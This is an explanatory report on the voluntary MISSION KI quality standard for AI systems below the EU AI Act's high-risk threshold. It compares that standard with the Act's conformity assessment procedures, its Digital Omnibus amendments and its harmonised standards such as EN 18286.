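# The MISSION KI quality standard and conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

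## What does the AI Act require, and what does it leave voluntary?

The MISSION KI quality standard is a voluntary set of criteria for checking the quality of artificial intelligence (AI) systems. A German consortium published it in November 2025 with federal funding. It covers systems below the "high-risk" threshold of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU amended it substantially in July 2026.

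Before selling a high-risk AI system, its provider must put it through a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider is the person or organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The Act has no such procedure for systems below the high-risk threshold, but MISSION KI offers a voluntary check for them. Its standard uses the term "low-risk AI" for these systems, which does not correspond to any category in the Act. Passing the MISSION KI check does not replace a conformity assessment, so a provider first needs to know whether its system is high-risk.

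### The tiers

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by their purpose. Article 5 bans some practices, and most of these bans, such as the one on social scoring, have applied since 2 February 2025. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two more that apply from 2 December 2026. One bans systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other bans systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The first would cover a "nudify" app sold by a Hamburg start-up, but not a general image generator that has reasonable and adequate safeguards against that use.

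An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. The first is through Annex I, a list of EU product laws. A system is high-risk under Annex I if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party assessment of the product. In Germany, software that looks for signs of a stroke in hospital scans would probably qualify. *Hochrisiko-KI-Anforderungen für KI-basierte Medizinprodukte* (2025), an overview by the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), sets out the requirements for manufacturers of such software. It came out of a pilot project on supervised test environments for AI.

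Machinery used to be on the same part of the list, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council moved it to Section B of Annex I, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must write matching AI requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. German machine builders will therefore have to meet much the same requirements under a different law.

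The second route into the high-risk class is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. The law firm Garrigues gives education and employment as examples. Software that ranks job applicants falls under employment. Under Article 6(3), a listed system is not classed as high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider then has to document that judgement before marketing the system and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can ask to see the reasoning.

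Article 50 adds transparency duties for certain systems, whether or not they are high-risk. A German savings bank's chatbot has to make clear to customers that they are dealing with a machine. Anyone publishing a deepfake has to disclose it, and providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have to mark the output as artificial. According to the European Commission, the duties on marking and deepfakes start on 2 August 2026. For generators already on the market by then, the Omnibus gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add the marking. The Slovenian regulator AKOS notes that the delay did not apply to the other transparency duties, such as those for chatbots.

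The last tier covers all other AI systems, and the Act requires little of them. One example is a camera system that checks paintwork at a car plant. The Omnibus makes clear that AI used solely for convenience, performance optimisation or quality control unrelated to safety is not a safety component. The provider defines the system's intended purpose, so the classification depends heavily on how it describes its own product. However, if a failure would endanger health and safety, the system counts as a safety component regardless of that description. These clarifications probably push some borderline products below the high-risk threshold, which would enlarge the group that MISSION KI was made for.

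The AI Act imposes transparency requirements on limited-risk systems. VDE's *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), a press release from the German electrical engineering association that helped write the standard, describes these as the only requirements such systems face. It omits one duty, in Article 4, which requires every provider and every deployer (an organisation that uses an AI system in its work) to support AI literacy among staff. Since July 2026, Article 4 has stated explicitly that no individual must reach a particular level of knowledge.

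Under Article 4a, the European Parliament and Council now also allow providers of low-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct harmful bias. Providers must meet strict conditions, including deleting the data afterwards. The article doesn't require them to look for bias, but it gives those that want to test voluntarily for discrimination, a topic the MISSION KI standard covers, a clearer legal basis for doing so.

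### What a high-risk provider must do

The core of the high-risk regime is seven requirements for the system and one large duty for the organisation behind it:

- Article 9: a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life and covers finding, reducing and testing for risks.
- Article 10: training, validation and test data of suitable quality, with checks for bias.
- Article 11: technical documentation, complete before the system goes on sale, from which an authority can judge compliance.
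- Article 12: automatic logging of events while the system runs.
- Article 13: instructions that let deployers understand the system's output and its limits.
- Article 14: a design that lets people oversee the system and, where necessary, override or stop it.
- Article 15: appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.
- Article 17: a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures that keep the provider's products compliant.

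Some of these requirements are lighter for smaller companies. They may supply the technical documentation in a simplified form, using a template that the Commission must produce, and notified bodies (the independent testing organisations that carry out some conformity assessments) must accept that form. Article 17 ties the scale of quality management to the size of the provider, although the required level of protection stays the same. The Omnibus also lets small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises meet parts of the quality management duty in a simplified way, which only microenterprises could do before. Separately, a system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on products with digital elements, counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15.

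### When the duties start

None of these eight duties applies yet. The original date for Annex III systems was 2 August 2026, and guides written before that summer will still give it. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed a change, in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), document COM(2025) 836. The European Parliament and Council adopted the final regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The high-risk duties now apply from:

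- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use (Annex III);
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because of product law (Annex I).

Both dates are fixed. The recitals, the part of an EU law that gives its reasons, attribute the delay to late technical standards and to member states' slowness in setting up their authorities.

A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a given type and model before the relevant date can also keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as its design does not change significantly. The Munich applicant-ranking tool could remain outside those duties indefinitely if it reaches the market in 2026 and stays as it is. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Some products are therefore high-risk by use but exempt from the high-risk requirements. The MISSION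 KI standard does not cover these products, because it is for systems below the high-risk threshold.

### Codes of conduct under Article 95

For systems outside the high-risk class, the Act relies on encouragement. Article 95, as amended (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 95*), provides for two kinds of voluntary codes of conduct. The first kind may apply some or all of the requirements in Chapter III, Section 2 to systems that are not high-risk. That section contains Articles 9 to 15 but not the quality management duty of Article 17, which is in Section 3. The second kind can cover AI systems of any class and set goals on matters such as the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, energy use, AI literacy, inclusive design and the protection of vulnerable people. These codes need clear objectives and indicators to measure progress.

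Individual providers or deployers, or organisations that represent them, may draw up a code. They can involve other interested parties, including civil society groups and academics. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that helps supervise the Act, and the member states must "encourage and facilitate" such codes and consider the needs of small and medium-sized companies. Since July 2026 they must also consider the needs of "small mid-caps", firms slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized. Article 95 does not require the AI Office to approve codes, and it does not create a register of them.

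Article 95 also attaches no legal benefit to following a code of conduct. The benefit companies would most like is a presumption of conformity, under which authorities assume that a product meets the law. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI standardisation* explains that this presumption comes from meeting harmonised standards, the European technical standards written to support a particular law. Article 95 offers no such presumption, which makes sense because a low-risk system has no high-risk requirements to meet. The similarly named codes of practice are a separate instrument covering general-purpose AI models and the marking of AI-generated content, and they bring no presumption of conformity either.

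No source says that the AI Office or the German government has recognised the MISSION KI standard as a code of conduct under Article 95. VDE did not mention the article when it announced the standard. The OECD's *MISSION KI*, a detailed entry in a catalogue of AI tools that the organisation lists without vetting, does not mention it either. Article 95 contains no approval procedure, so it is unclear what formal recognition would involve.

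The MISSION KI standard has a similar purpose to an Article 95 code of conduct. It builds on the same ethics guidelines that Article 95 names, and the OECD points out that the principles in those guidelines also underlie the Act's own requirements. But a code of conduct is a promise about how a company will behave, whereas the standard provides a method for testing one system. The standard was also written mostly by testers, researchers and consultants, not by providers or their representatives. Article 95 allows a single company to draw up a code, so a provider could probably write a short one committing itself to assess its products under the MISSION KI standard.

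### From a promised label to a standard and a portal

Volker Wissing, then federal digital minister, launched MISSION KI in May 2023, before the AI Act was law. acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, ran it until December 2025. The federal government provided 32 million euros according to acatech's announcement *MISSION KI* (24 November 2023), or 32.5 million according to the project's later web page, acatech's *MISSION KI*. Only part of that can have gone to the quality standard, because the initiative also worked on data sharing between industries, supported start-ups and opened AI centres in Berlin and Kaiserslautern.

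The November 2023 announcement also introduced the consortium that would develop the testing criteria. It had six members:

- PwC Germany, the consulting and auditing firm;
- Fraunhofer IAIS, a research institute for intelligent analysis and information systems;
- VDE, which writes technical standards and tests products;
- TÜV AI.Lab, from the TÜV family of inspection companies;
- the AI Quality & Testing Hub;
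- CertifAI.

acatech described MISSION KI's goal as a voluntary AI quality label that private and industrial users could rely on. VDE's *Newly founded MISSION KI initiative develops seal of approval for artificial intelligence* (2023) and Fraunhofer IAIS's *Neu gegründete Initiative MISSION KI entwickelt Gütesiegel für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023) both called it a seal of approval ("Gütesiegel") and gave the same reason for developing one. The coming AI Act would regulate high-risk systems in detail and require only transparency from the rest, so a seal could establish minimum requirements where the law had none.

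Two years later, the partners instead presented a voluntary quality standard and a digital testing portal. The launch took place in Berlin on 26 November 2025, a week after the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk rules. The portal guides a company through the assessment step by step and produces a test report showing how far the system meets the criteria and where it could improve. VDE suggested using the report in talks with investors and customers and in public tenders. Its announcement did not mention the earlier idea of a label or list CertifAI as a partner.

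The change from a seal to a report affects what a customer gets. A buyer can recognise a seal at a glance and trust that somebody controls who may display it. A report has to be read, and the company may have written it about its own product, since outside validation is optional under this standard. VDE now sells workshops and support throughout an assessment, according to its *Quality Evaluation of Low-Risk AI Systems* (2026), and the customer again receives a report at the end. At least one source, Fraunhofer IAIS's *Offerings for AI assurance & AI assessments*, still presents the institute's MISSION KI work under the heading of a voluntary quality label.

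## How does a MISSION KI assessment work, and what does a pass show?

A company can carry out an entire MISSION KI assessment itself. It describes its system, works out how much harm a malfunction could do, and rates the system against a catalogue of criteria. The result is a pass or a fail, with a supporting report. acatech's entry in the OECD catalogue describes the procedure in a summary of the November 2025 standard and an older, more detailed account. Where the two differ, the newer summary is the better guide.

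### The procedure

The assessor first records what the system is for, what its main components are, how it connects to other software and where people will use it. VDE also includes data management and the system's limitations in this step. The result holds only for the purpose recorded in this description.

In the next step, the protection needs analysis, the assessor considers what damage or disadvantage could follow if the system did not work as intended, and rates the need for protection as high, moderate or low for each requirement. The assessment always covers reliability, but the assessor can leave out any of the other five quality dimensions, wholly or partly, under conditions the standard defines. This can save a start-up a lot of work. A company can also use the analysis to make its own test easier, because a lower protection need means a lower pass mark and nobody outside the company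 has to check the analysis.

The assessor then rates the system against the catalogue, which has four levels known as VCIO (values, criteria, indicators, observables). The values are the six quality dimensions, and each has one or more criteria. Indicators break a criterion down into narrower points, and observables are the things an assessor can actually check. The older part of acatech's entry lists these criteria:

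| Quality dimension | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Performance and robustness; fallback plans and general safety |
| AI-specific cybersecurity | Resistance to AI-specific attacks |
| Data quality, protection and governance | Data quality and integrity; protection of personal data; protection of proprietary data; data access |
| Non-discrimination | Avoidance of unjustified bias; accessibility and universal design; stakeholder participation |
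| Transparency | Traceability and documentation; explainability and interpretability; external communication |
| Human oversight and control | Human capacity to act; human supervision |

Most of this material is older than MISSION KI. The catalogue draws mainly on three documents:

- VDE SPEC 90012, a VDE specification for describing the trustworthiness of AI systems;
- the AI assessment catalogue of Fraunhofer IAIS, a detailed questionnaire for assessors;
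- AIC4, a set of criteria for AI cloud services from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI).

*AI Act / KI-VO und Standardisierung* (Meyer-Vitali, 2025), an overview of AI standards, also lists AIC4 and the Fraunhofer catalogue among the important sources in the field.

Each observable gets a grade from A, the strongest fulfilment, to D, which means the system does not meet the requirement. The standard ties the grades to specific expectations, such as analyses the company must have done, measures it must have put in place and, where relevant, an explicit decision to accept the remaining risk. The company should support its grades with documents and technical tests. The online portal stores this documentation and gives access to a collection of testing tools. The portal's code is open source and available on GitHub.

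An optional outside validation comes next. The standard also includes a template for the final report and guidance on monitoring whether the result is still valid.

To pass, a system must reach the target level on every criterion. The assessor combines the observables' grades into one rating per criterion and compares it with the minimum required by the system's protection need, which is an A if the need is high. In the older account, the test applied to each of the six dimensions instead. The change probably makes the standard stricter, because a company can no longer offset poor explainability with excellent documentation within the transparency dimension.

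### An illustrative example

acatech uses an AI that optimises power distribution to explain the protection needs analysis. The choice is slightly awkward, because Annex III of the AI Act covers safety components in the supply of electricity, so some systems of this type are high-risk. Suppose, then, that a start-up sells a tool that only recommends how to spread load across a regional grid to reduce losses. Staff approve each recommendation, and separate equipment protects the lines from overload whatever the tool recommends.

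Every assessment covers reliability. Non-discrimination matters little for this tool, because it works with technical parameters and makes no decisions about individuals. Operators and regulators must be able to check why the tool recommended a particular distribution, so the start-up sets a high protection need for transparency and prepares to show an A on the transparency criteria.

The following example shows how one of those criteria could be assessed. The value and criterion come from the catalogue, but the indicator, observables and grades are invented.

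- **Value:** transparency.
- **Criterion:** explainability and interpretability, with a high protection need and therefore a target of A.
- **Indicator:** whether control-room staff can find out why the tool made a recommendation.
- **Observable 1:** the tool displays the main factors behind each recommendation, such as forecast demand and line capacity. It does so on normal days but not during unusual weather, so the assessor gives it a B.
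- **Observable 2:** tests show that staff can use the explanations to spot a bad recommendation. The start-up has run such tests only with its own developers, so this is also a B.

With two Bs, the criterion cannot reach an A, however the assessor combines them, so the tool fails the whole assessment even if it gets an A on everything else. To pass, the start-up would have to extend the explanations to unusual weather, repeat the tests with control-room staff and grade the criterion again.

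The same two Bs might be enough for a film recommender. Its protection need for explainability would probably be moderate or low, so the pass mark would be lower.

### What a pass leaves open

acatech calls the outcome a plausibility check. A pass indicates that the documented measures appear appropriate for the protection needs the company identified. It does not quantify the residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after all the measures are in place. A grid operator could not tell from a pass how often the tool will recommend something costly or wrong.

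Two products can also pass with different grades, so a pass alone is not enough to compare them. One system may have needed an A for human oversight, while another had a low protection need there and passed with a weaker grade. A customer has to read the protection needs analysis and decide whether it fits their own use of the system. A hospital that buys scheduling software, for example, may have more to lose from an error than the office-based firms its developer had in mind.

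A result covers only the version the company assessed. It becomes invalid if the intended purpose changes, if the company significantly modifies the system, or if outside conditions shift materially. For example, if thousands of households in the region install heat pumps, demand will follow patterns that were not in the grid tool's training data, a problem known as drift. Companies that update their models every few weeks will have to decide each time whether the change is significant, and will probably need to repeat parts of the assessment often.

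### Overlap with the high-risk requirements

The standard and the AI Act cover many of the same subjects because both draw on the EU's ethics guidelines. The table compares the standard's criteria with the eight duties for high-risk systems by subject. Even where the overlap is large, the detailed requirements may differ.

| High-risk duty in the AI Act | Closest part of a MISSION KI assessment | Overlap |
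|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Protection needs analysis; monitoring of validity | Partial |
| Data and data governance (Article 10) | Data quality and integrity; avoidance of unjustified bias | Large |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Use case description; traceability and documentation; report | Partial |
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | Traceability and documentation | Small |
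| Information for deployers (Article 13) | Explainability; external communication | Large |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Human capacity to act; human supervision | Large |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Reliability; AI-specific cybersecurity | Large |
| Quality management system (Article 17) | None | None |

The biggest gap is quality management. A MISSION KI assessment examines one system, so a start-up could get an A on every criterion and still have none of the company-wide procedures that Article 17 requires.

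The standard overlaps only partly with the AI Act's requirements on risk management, and even less with those on logging. The protection needs analysis examines what could go wrong, but it is used to set pass marks for a single assessment, while Article 9 requires risk management throughout the product's life. A company might well use event logs as evidence of traceability, but the catalogue has no criterion specifically for automatic logging over the system's lifetime.

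The Act also requires a high-risk provider to address all of Articles 9 to 15, even requirements that matter little for the product, although what counts as enough depends on the system's purpose. Under MISSION KI, by contrast, the grid start-up could leave out most of the non-discrimination assessment. The standard also includes some topics that those articles don't treat as separate requirements, such as stakeholder participation.

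### Two trials of the Fraunhofer catalogue

The closest published evidence on how such an assessment works in practice comes from two Austrian trials of the Fraunhofer IAIS catalogue. The trials did not test the MISSION KI standard itself, but they are relevant because the catalogue is one of the standard's three main sources, covers six very similar dimensions and also begins with an analysis of protection requirements.

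In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald assessed the software behind RIOT, an art installation in which a film changes course according to the viewer's facial expression. A webcam photographs the viewer, and the open-source program EmoPy classifies the face as angry, afraid, calm or surprised. The researchers worked from the code, articles and videos, with some help from a former lead developer, and filled the gaps with assumptions.

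They found a medium risk in four dimensions (fairness, autonomy and control, reliability, and data protection) and examined two of them in detail. They judged that the system could be certified on reliability after better testing and documentation. It failed clearly on fairness because its developers had defined neither a measure of fairness nor the groups to compare. The assessment ended there because no development team was left to fix these problems.

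Autischer and colleagues found the catalogue thorough and good at separating the AI model from the software around it. They also found it slow to use, with some near-duplicate questions and little guidance on how to answer them. It relied on documentation and did not require the assessor to examine the code.

For the follow-up, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt the emotion recognition model to improve and reassess it. The rebuilt model was right about 54% of the time, which is poor but well above the 25% expected from guessing among four emotions. Further tests found a flaw that was not visible in the accuracy figure: the model's average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, so it was spreading its confidence almost evenly across all four emotions. The original software may not have had this flaw, because the rebuilt model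 was much smaller, with about 1,700 adjustable parameters compared with 15,640 in the original.

The researchers then built a larger network, added a third set of training images and labelled every image by gender, race and age group. They also trained the model on altered images that imitated bad lighting, blur and head coverings. Accuracy rose to 68% and average confidence to 79%. The accuracy figures come from different sets of images, so part of the gain may be because the new images were easier.

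With the new labels, the researchers could check fairness for the first time. Accuracy was 70% for women and 66% for men. It was almost 70% for white people, 67% for Asian people and 62% for African Americans, a spread they considered acceptable. For people aged 70 and over it was only 46%, below the 60% minimum they applied to the system as a whole. They nevertheless concluded that the model met the catalogue's criteria for both reliability and fairness. They had found no additional training images of older people, and older people were not the installation's main audience.

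That may be a defensible decision for an art installation, and the researchers reported it openly. But it shows how much a self-assessment depends on the people doing it. In this case, the same people built the system, judged which gaps were acceptable and made the exception. A company using the MISSION KI standard without outside validation would have similar freedom. Autischer and colleagues acknowledge that an independent assessment would have added validation.

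They found the catalogue most useful as a guide during development and stress that it does not replace the Act's conformity assessment. The low confidence scores also support running the technical tests that MISSION KI encourages, since a company that relied on its existing documents could have missed the problem. Both trials are limited as evidence, though, because they come from the same team, concern one application and cover only two of six dimensions. Emotion recognition is also a high-risk use under Annex III, so such a system would normally be outside MISSION KI's scope.

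### Pilots and uptake

There is little evidence on the MISSION KI standard itself. The project presented a first version in October 2024. In *Trusted AI as a Location Advantage* (2025), an interview published by the German internet industry association eco, deputy project manager Simon Boffen said the team was testing the standard in real applications to make sure it was practical.

The best-documented pilots took place in medicine and healthcare. DFKI's *TrustifAI*, a project page from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists five test cases for the quality criteria and testing methods that the centre developed for MISSION KI:

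- detecting skin cancer in magnified images of the skin;
- identifying risks before doctors insert a breathing tube, using medical video;
- supporting decisions about tumour treatment;
- forecasting demand for ambulances;
- training therapists in outpatient clinics.

DFKI gives no results for any of these cases. They are also an odd choice for a standard for low-risk systems. Software that detects skin cancer would probably be high-risk as a medical device, and the intubation and tumour tools may be too. DFKI says its methods are meant particularly for high-risk applications. Good results from these cases would show that the methods can handle demanding systems, but not whether a small company with a simple product would find the standard worth the effort.

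In January 2026, the standard's entry in the OECD catalogue listed no use cases. This is weak evidence of low uptake, because the standard was only two months old and users have to submit cases themselves. VDE has advertised its paid support since February 2026 without naming a client or publishing an assessment.

The partners nevertheless promise many benefits. Boffen told eco that comparable quality criteria would help companies using the standard stand out in the market. He also spoke of an "efficient quality certification", although the published procedure doesn't require a certifier. VDE also promises customer trust, market success, protection of the manufacturer's reputation, preparation for future regulation and lower liability risks.

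The procedure alone makes some of these benefits plausible. A small company that has worked through the catalogue will have an organised file to show investors and public buyers, and will probably have found some faults. The overlap with Articles 10 and 13 to 15 supports Fraunhofer IAIS's description of the standard as compatible with the AI Act, but it doesn't show that a system that passes complies with the Act.

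Other claims are harder to accept. Two reports may not be comparable without outside validation, because companies grade themselves and set their own protection needs, yet VDE expects public buyers to use the uniform criteria to compare AI products. In a liability case, a good report might help a manufacturer show that it took care, but a report that records a weakness the manufacturer never fixed could help the other side. On market success, neither VDE nor acatech has published any figures on sales, tenders won or customers' reactions.

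## How is a high-risk system assessed, and what do harmonised standards change?

Many providers of high-risk AI systems will assess their own products, much as companies do under the MISSION KI standard, but the AI Act specifies what they must check and holds them legally responsible for the result. For some systems, it also requires a notified body. Article 43 determines which procedure applies. The European Commission's online copy, *Article 43*, predates the July 2026 amendment, but the amendment rewrote only the third paragraph, on AI in regulated products, so the other paragraphs are still current.

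### The choice of procedure

A provider should first check whether its system belongs to a product covered by Section A of Annex I, such as a medical device, a toy or a lift. If so, the provider follows the assessment procedure in that product's own law, even if the system also appears in Annex III. The AI Act's requirements become part of that procedure, so the hospital software that looks for signs of a stroke goes through a single assessment under medical device law.

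This route used to have a gap. Some product laws don't require anyone to examine the manufacturer's quality management, and the original AI Act did not add that check, as Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. The four researchers work at the German Accreditation Body, which vouches for the competence of testing organisations, but write in their own names. They also warned that the Commission's proposed amendment added the quality management check but dropped the compulsory examination of the AI system itself. The final text requires both checks.

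Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt as a fallback. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, so that the matching AI Act duties can be reduced.

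Outside Section A, the answer depends on the system's place in Annex III:

| System | Procedure | Notified body? |
|---|---|---|
| Product under Annex I, Section A | The product law's own procedure, plus the AI Act's requirements | Depends on the product law |
| Annex III, points 2 to 8 (such as education, employment and critical infrastructure) | Internal control under Annex VI | No |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics), with harmonised standards or common specifications fully applied | Internal control or Annex VII | The provider chooses |
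| Annex III, point 1, in other cases | Annex VII | Yes |

There are two exceptions for biometric systems. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a market surveillance authority replaces the notified body in an Annex VII assessment. If one company develops both a general-purpose AI model and a biometric system based on it, the AI Office is responsible for any third-party assessment. The Commission then has a notified body carry out the assessment on its behalf, and the provider pays.

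### A recruitment tool

The Munich company's software for ranking job applicants falls under point 4 of Annex III, employment, so the company uses internal control. Annex VI, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, sets out this procedure in three steps. The company verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17. It examines its technical documentation to decide whether the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It also checks that its design and development process and its plans for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation.

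Annex VI contains no catalogue of questions, no grades and no report template, and in that respect it gives a company less guidance than a MISSION KI assessment. The Munich company has to decide for itself how to show, for example, that the ranking doesn't disadvantage older applicants or that recruiters can overrule it. Nobody outside the company has to look at the file before the tool goes on sale.

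The company then signs an EU declaration of conformity, in which it takes responsibility for the tool's compliance, and keeps it available to the authorities for ten years. It also adds the CE marking, which indicates that a product meets the EU laws that require the marking. Under the European Commission's *Article 48*, a digital marking for software used online must be easy to reach through the interface or a machine-readable code. The Munich tool's marking carries no notified body's number, so buyers can tell that the company did the assessment alone.

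As the last step before sale, the company registers itself and the tool in an EU database, under the European Commission's *Article 49*. A private employer that buys the tool has nothing to register, but a city administration must register its use. Critical infrastructure systems go into national registers instead, and high-risk systems for policing, migration and border control go into a non-public section of the EU database. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, systems that are high-risk only through product law do not need to be registered.

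The company must repeat the assessment if it substantially modifies the tool. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose (definition reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the Munich company starts selling its tool to help employers decide whom to promote, the tool probably needs a new assessment. If the tool keeps learning from new applications, changes that the company defined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications.

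MISSION KI is stricter in that a result also lapses when outside conditions change materially, whereas the Act's definition covers only changes to the system. If a recession changed who applies for jobs, the Munich company would have to detect the effects through its monitoring, but the recession alone would not trigger a new conformity assessment under the Act.

### A biometric system

Suppose a Cologne company's software reads the facial expressions of paid test viewers while they watch adverts. This is emotion recognition, which falls under point 1 of Annex III, as do remote biometric identification and biometric categorisation. The company may use internal control only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover the requirements for high-risk systems and it has applied them fully. If it applies only part of a standard, it needs a notified body. If the Commission has cited a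 standard with a restriction, the company needs a notified body for the restricted part.

EN 18286, the first AI Act standard that the Commission cited, covers quality management but not the requirements for the system itself, such as data quality or accuracy. Following it would therefore not be enough for the Cologne company to assess its own product. The company will need a notified body unless further standards or common specifications arrive before the duties begin in December 2027.

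The company can choose any notified body designated for this kind of system. It submits its quality management system and technical documentation, and declares that it has not made the same applications to another notified body, so it cannot try several assessors at once. Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, the notified body decides whether the company's procedures satisfy Article 17, and then examines the product's technical documentation. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data. It may ask for more evidence or further tests, and if the company's own tests are unconvincing, the notified body must carry out suitable tests itself.

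The notified body can access the trained model and its parameters only where necessary and after it has exhausted all other reasonable means, and it has to give reasons for the request. This still goes well beyond a MISSION KI self-assessment, in which the company chooses what evidence to examine.

If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate, which for Annex III systems is valid for up to four years and renewable under Article 44. If the body refuses, it must give detailed reasons. A company whose training data were inadequate must retrain the system before applying again. In their Austrian trial, Autischer and colleagues accepted their own emotion recognition model despite its poor accuracy for older people. A notified body might have been stricter, especially if the Cologne company planned to use the system to test adverts on older people.

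After the notified body issues the certificate, the company has to tell it about planned changes that could affect the system's compliance or purpose. The notified body decides whether the changes need a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. It also audits the company periodically, may visit the premises where staff develop and test the system, and may run more tests.

### How a standard gains legal effect

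Harmonised standards are voluntary under the AI Act. A provider can show compliance in other ways, but then has to work out what a phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" means for its product. If the provider applies a standard that the Commission has cited, it benefits from the presumption of conformity. The European Commission explains that the authorities then have to prove that the product does not comply.

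Standards would therefore reduce legal uncertainty for the Munich company without changing the procedure. For the Cologne company, a complete set of standards would also make assessment by a notified body optional.

A standard has to pass through several stages before it has this effect:

1. The Commission sends a request to the European standards bodies, setting out which legal requirements the standards should cover. For the AI Act it asked for work in ten areas, including risk management, data, human oversight, cybersecurity and conformity assessment.
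2. JTC 21, the joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the draft. Experts join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings as observers but do not draft the text.
3. CEN and CENELEC open the draft to a public enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties can comment.
4. The national members normally hold a formal vote, after which CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
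5. The Commission reviews whether the published standard reflects the Act accurately.
6. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption takes effect.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC shortened this process because the AI standards were running late. Their technical boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. Under the exceptional measures in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 was also to finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups for final comments before the enquiry.

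When CEN and CENELEC skip the vote on a draft standard, they leave comments from the enquiry for the next version. If a consumer group spots a weak test for bias during the enquiry, the first edition may still contain that test, and companies may rely on that edition for their presumption of conformity.

### EN 18286 and the missing standards

The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286:2026, on quality management for providers of AI systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard gives companies in any sector a framework for governing, documenting and controlling an AI system over its life cycle.

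Many companies already use ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management. The Commission requested a new standard because it considered ISO/IEC 42001 insufficient: its aims and definitions do not match those of the quality management system the Act requires. An ISO certificate may help a company prepare, but it does not give a presumption of conformity.

EN 18286 mainly helps with Article 17, one of the eight main duties for providers of high-risk systems. CEN-CENELEC's announcement of the standard, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, therefore exaggerates when it claims that the standard "changes everything". A company could have excellent procedures and still sell a recruitment tool that is inaccurate or biased. For users of the MISSION KI standard, though, EN 18286 fills the gap on company-wide quality management.

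Two official texts describe the scope of the presumption differently. The European Commission's request for standards described it as applying to Articles 9 to 15, which leaves out Article 17 on quality management. The July 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for the requirements and obligations in Sections 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Section 3 includes Article 17. This suggests that lawmakers expect the presumption to cover quality management too. A provider should still check the Decision and the annex that links each clause of the standard to the Act, because following EN 18286 creates no presumption for requirements outside its cited scope.

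The drafts that matter most for the product itself include:

- **prEN 18228**, on risk management, which corresponds to Article 9;
- **prEN 18229**, on trustworthiness, including the accuracy and robustness that Article 15 requires;
- **prEN 18282**, on cybersecurity, also part of Article 15;
- **prEN 18285**, on conformity assessment.

The prefix "pr" marks a draft. When EN 18286 came out in July, CEN and CENELEC still described the standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging as future parts of the set. Once published, a standard must still be cited by the Commission to gain legal effect. The Commission cited EN 18286 about three months after its adoption. At that pace, a standard published in the summer of 2027 could gain legal effect before the December deadline, but the Cologne company would have very little time to apply it and avoid a notified body.

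The EU moved machinery to a separate regime, but machine builders will be able to use the same standards. Following the AI Act's harmonised standards will create a presumption of conformity under the machinery regulation until that regulation has AI standards of its own. The Commission must also request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and their product law together. These could save a medical device manufacturer from documenting the same test twice.

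### Why the MISSION KI standard gives no presumption

The MISSION KI standard has a similar name to these documents but a different legal position, regardless of its quality. Only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can produce European harmonised standards, and they do so at the Commission's request. A German consortium wrote the MISSION KI standard without such a request, and the Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal.

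This matters little for low-risk systems, but it matters if a company misjudges its system's class or later moves the system into a high-risk use. A good MISSION KI report might then provide evidence for the technical documentation, but the company would have to show that the evidence is sufficient for each requirement. For a biometric system, the report would not count as a harmonised standard, so the company could not rely on it to choose internal control.

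### Disputes over self-assessment

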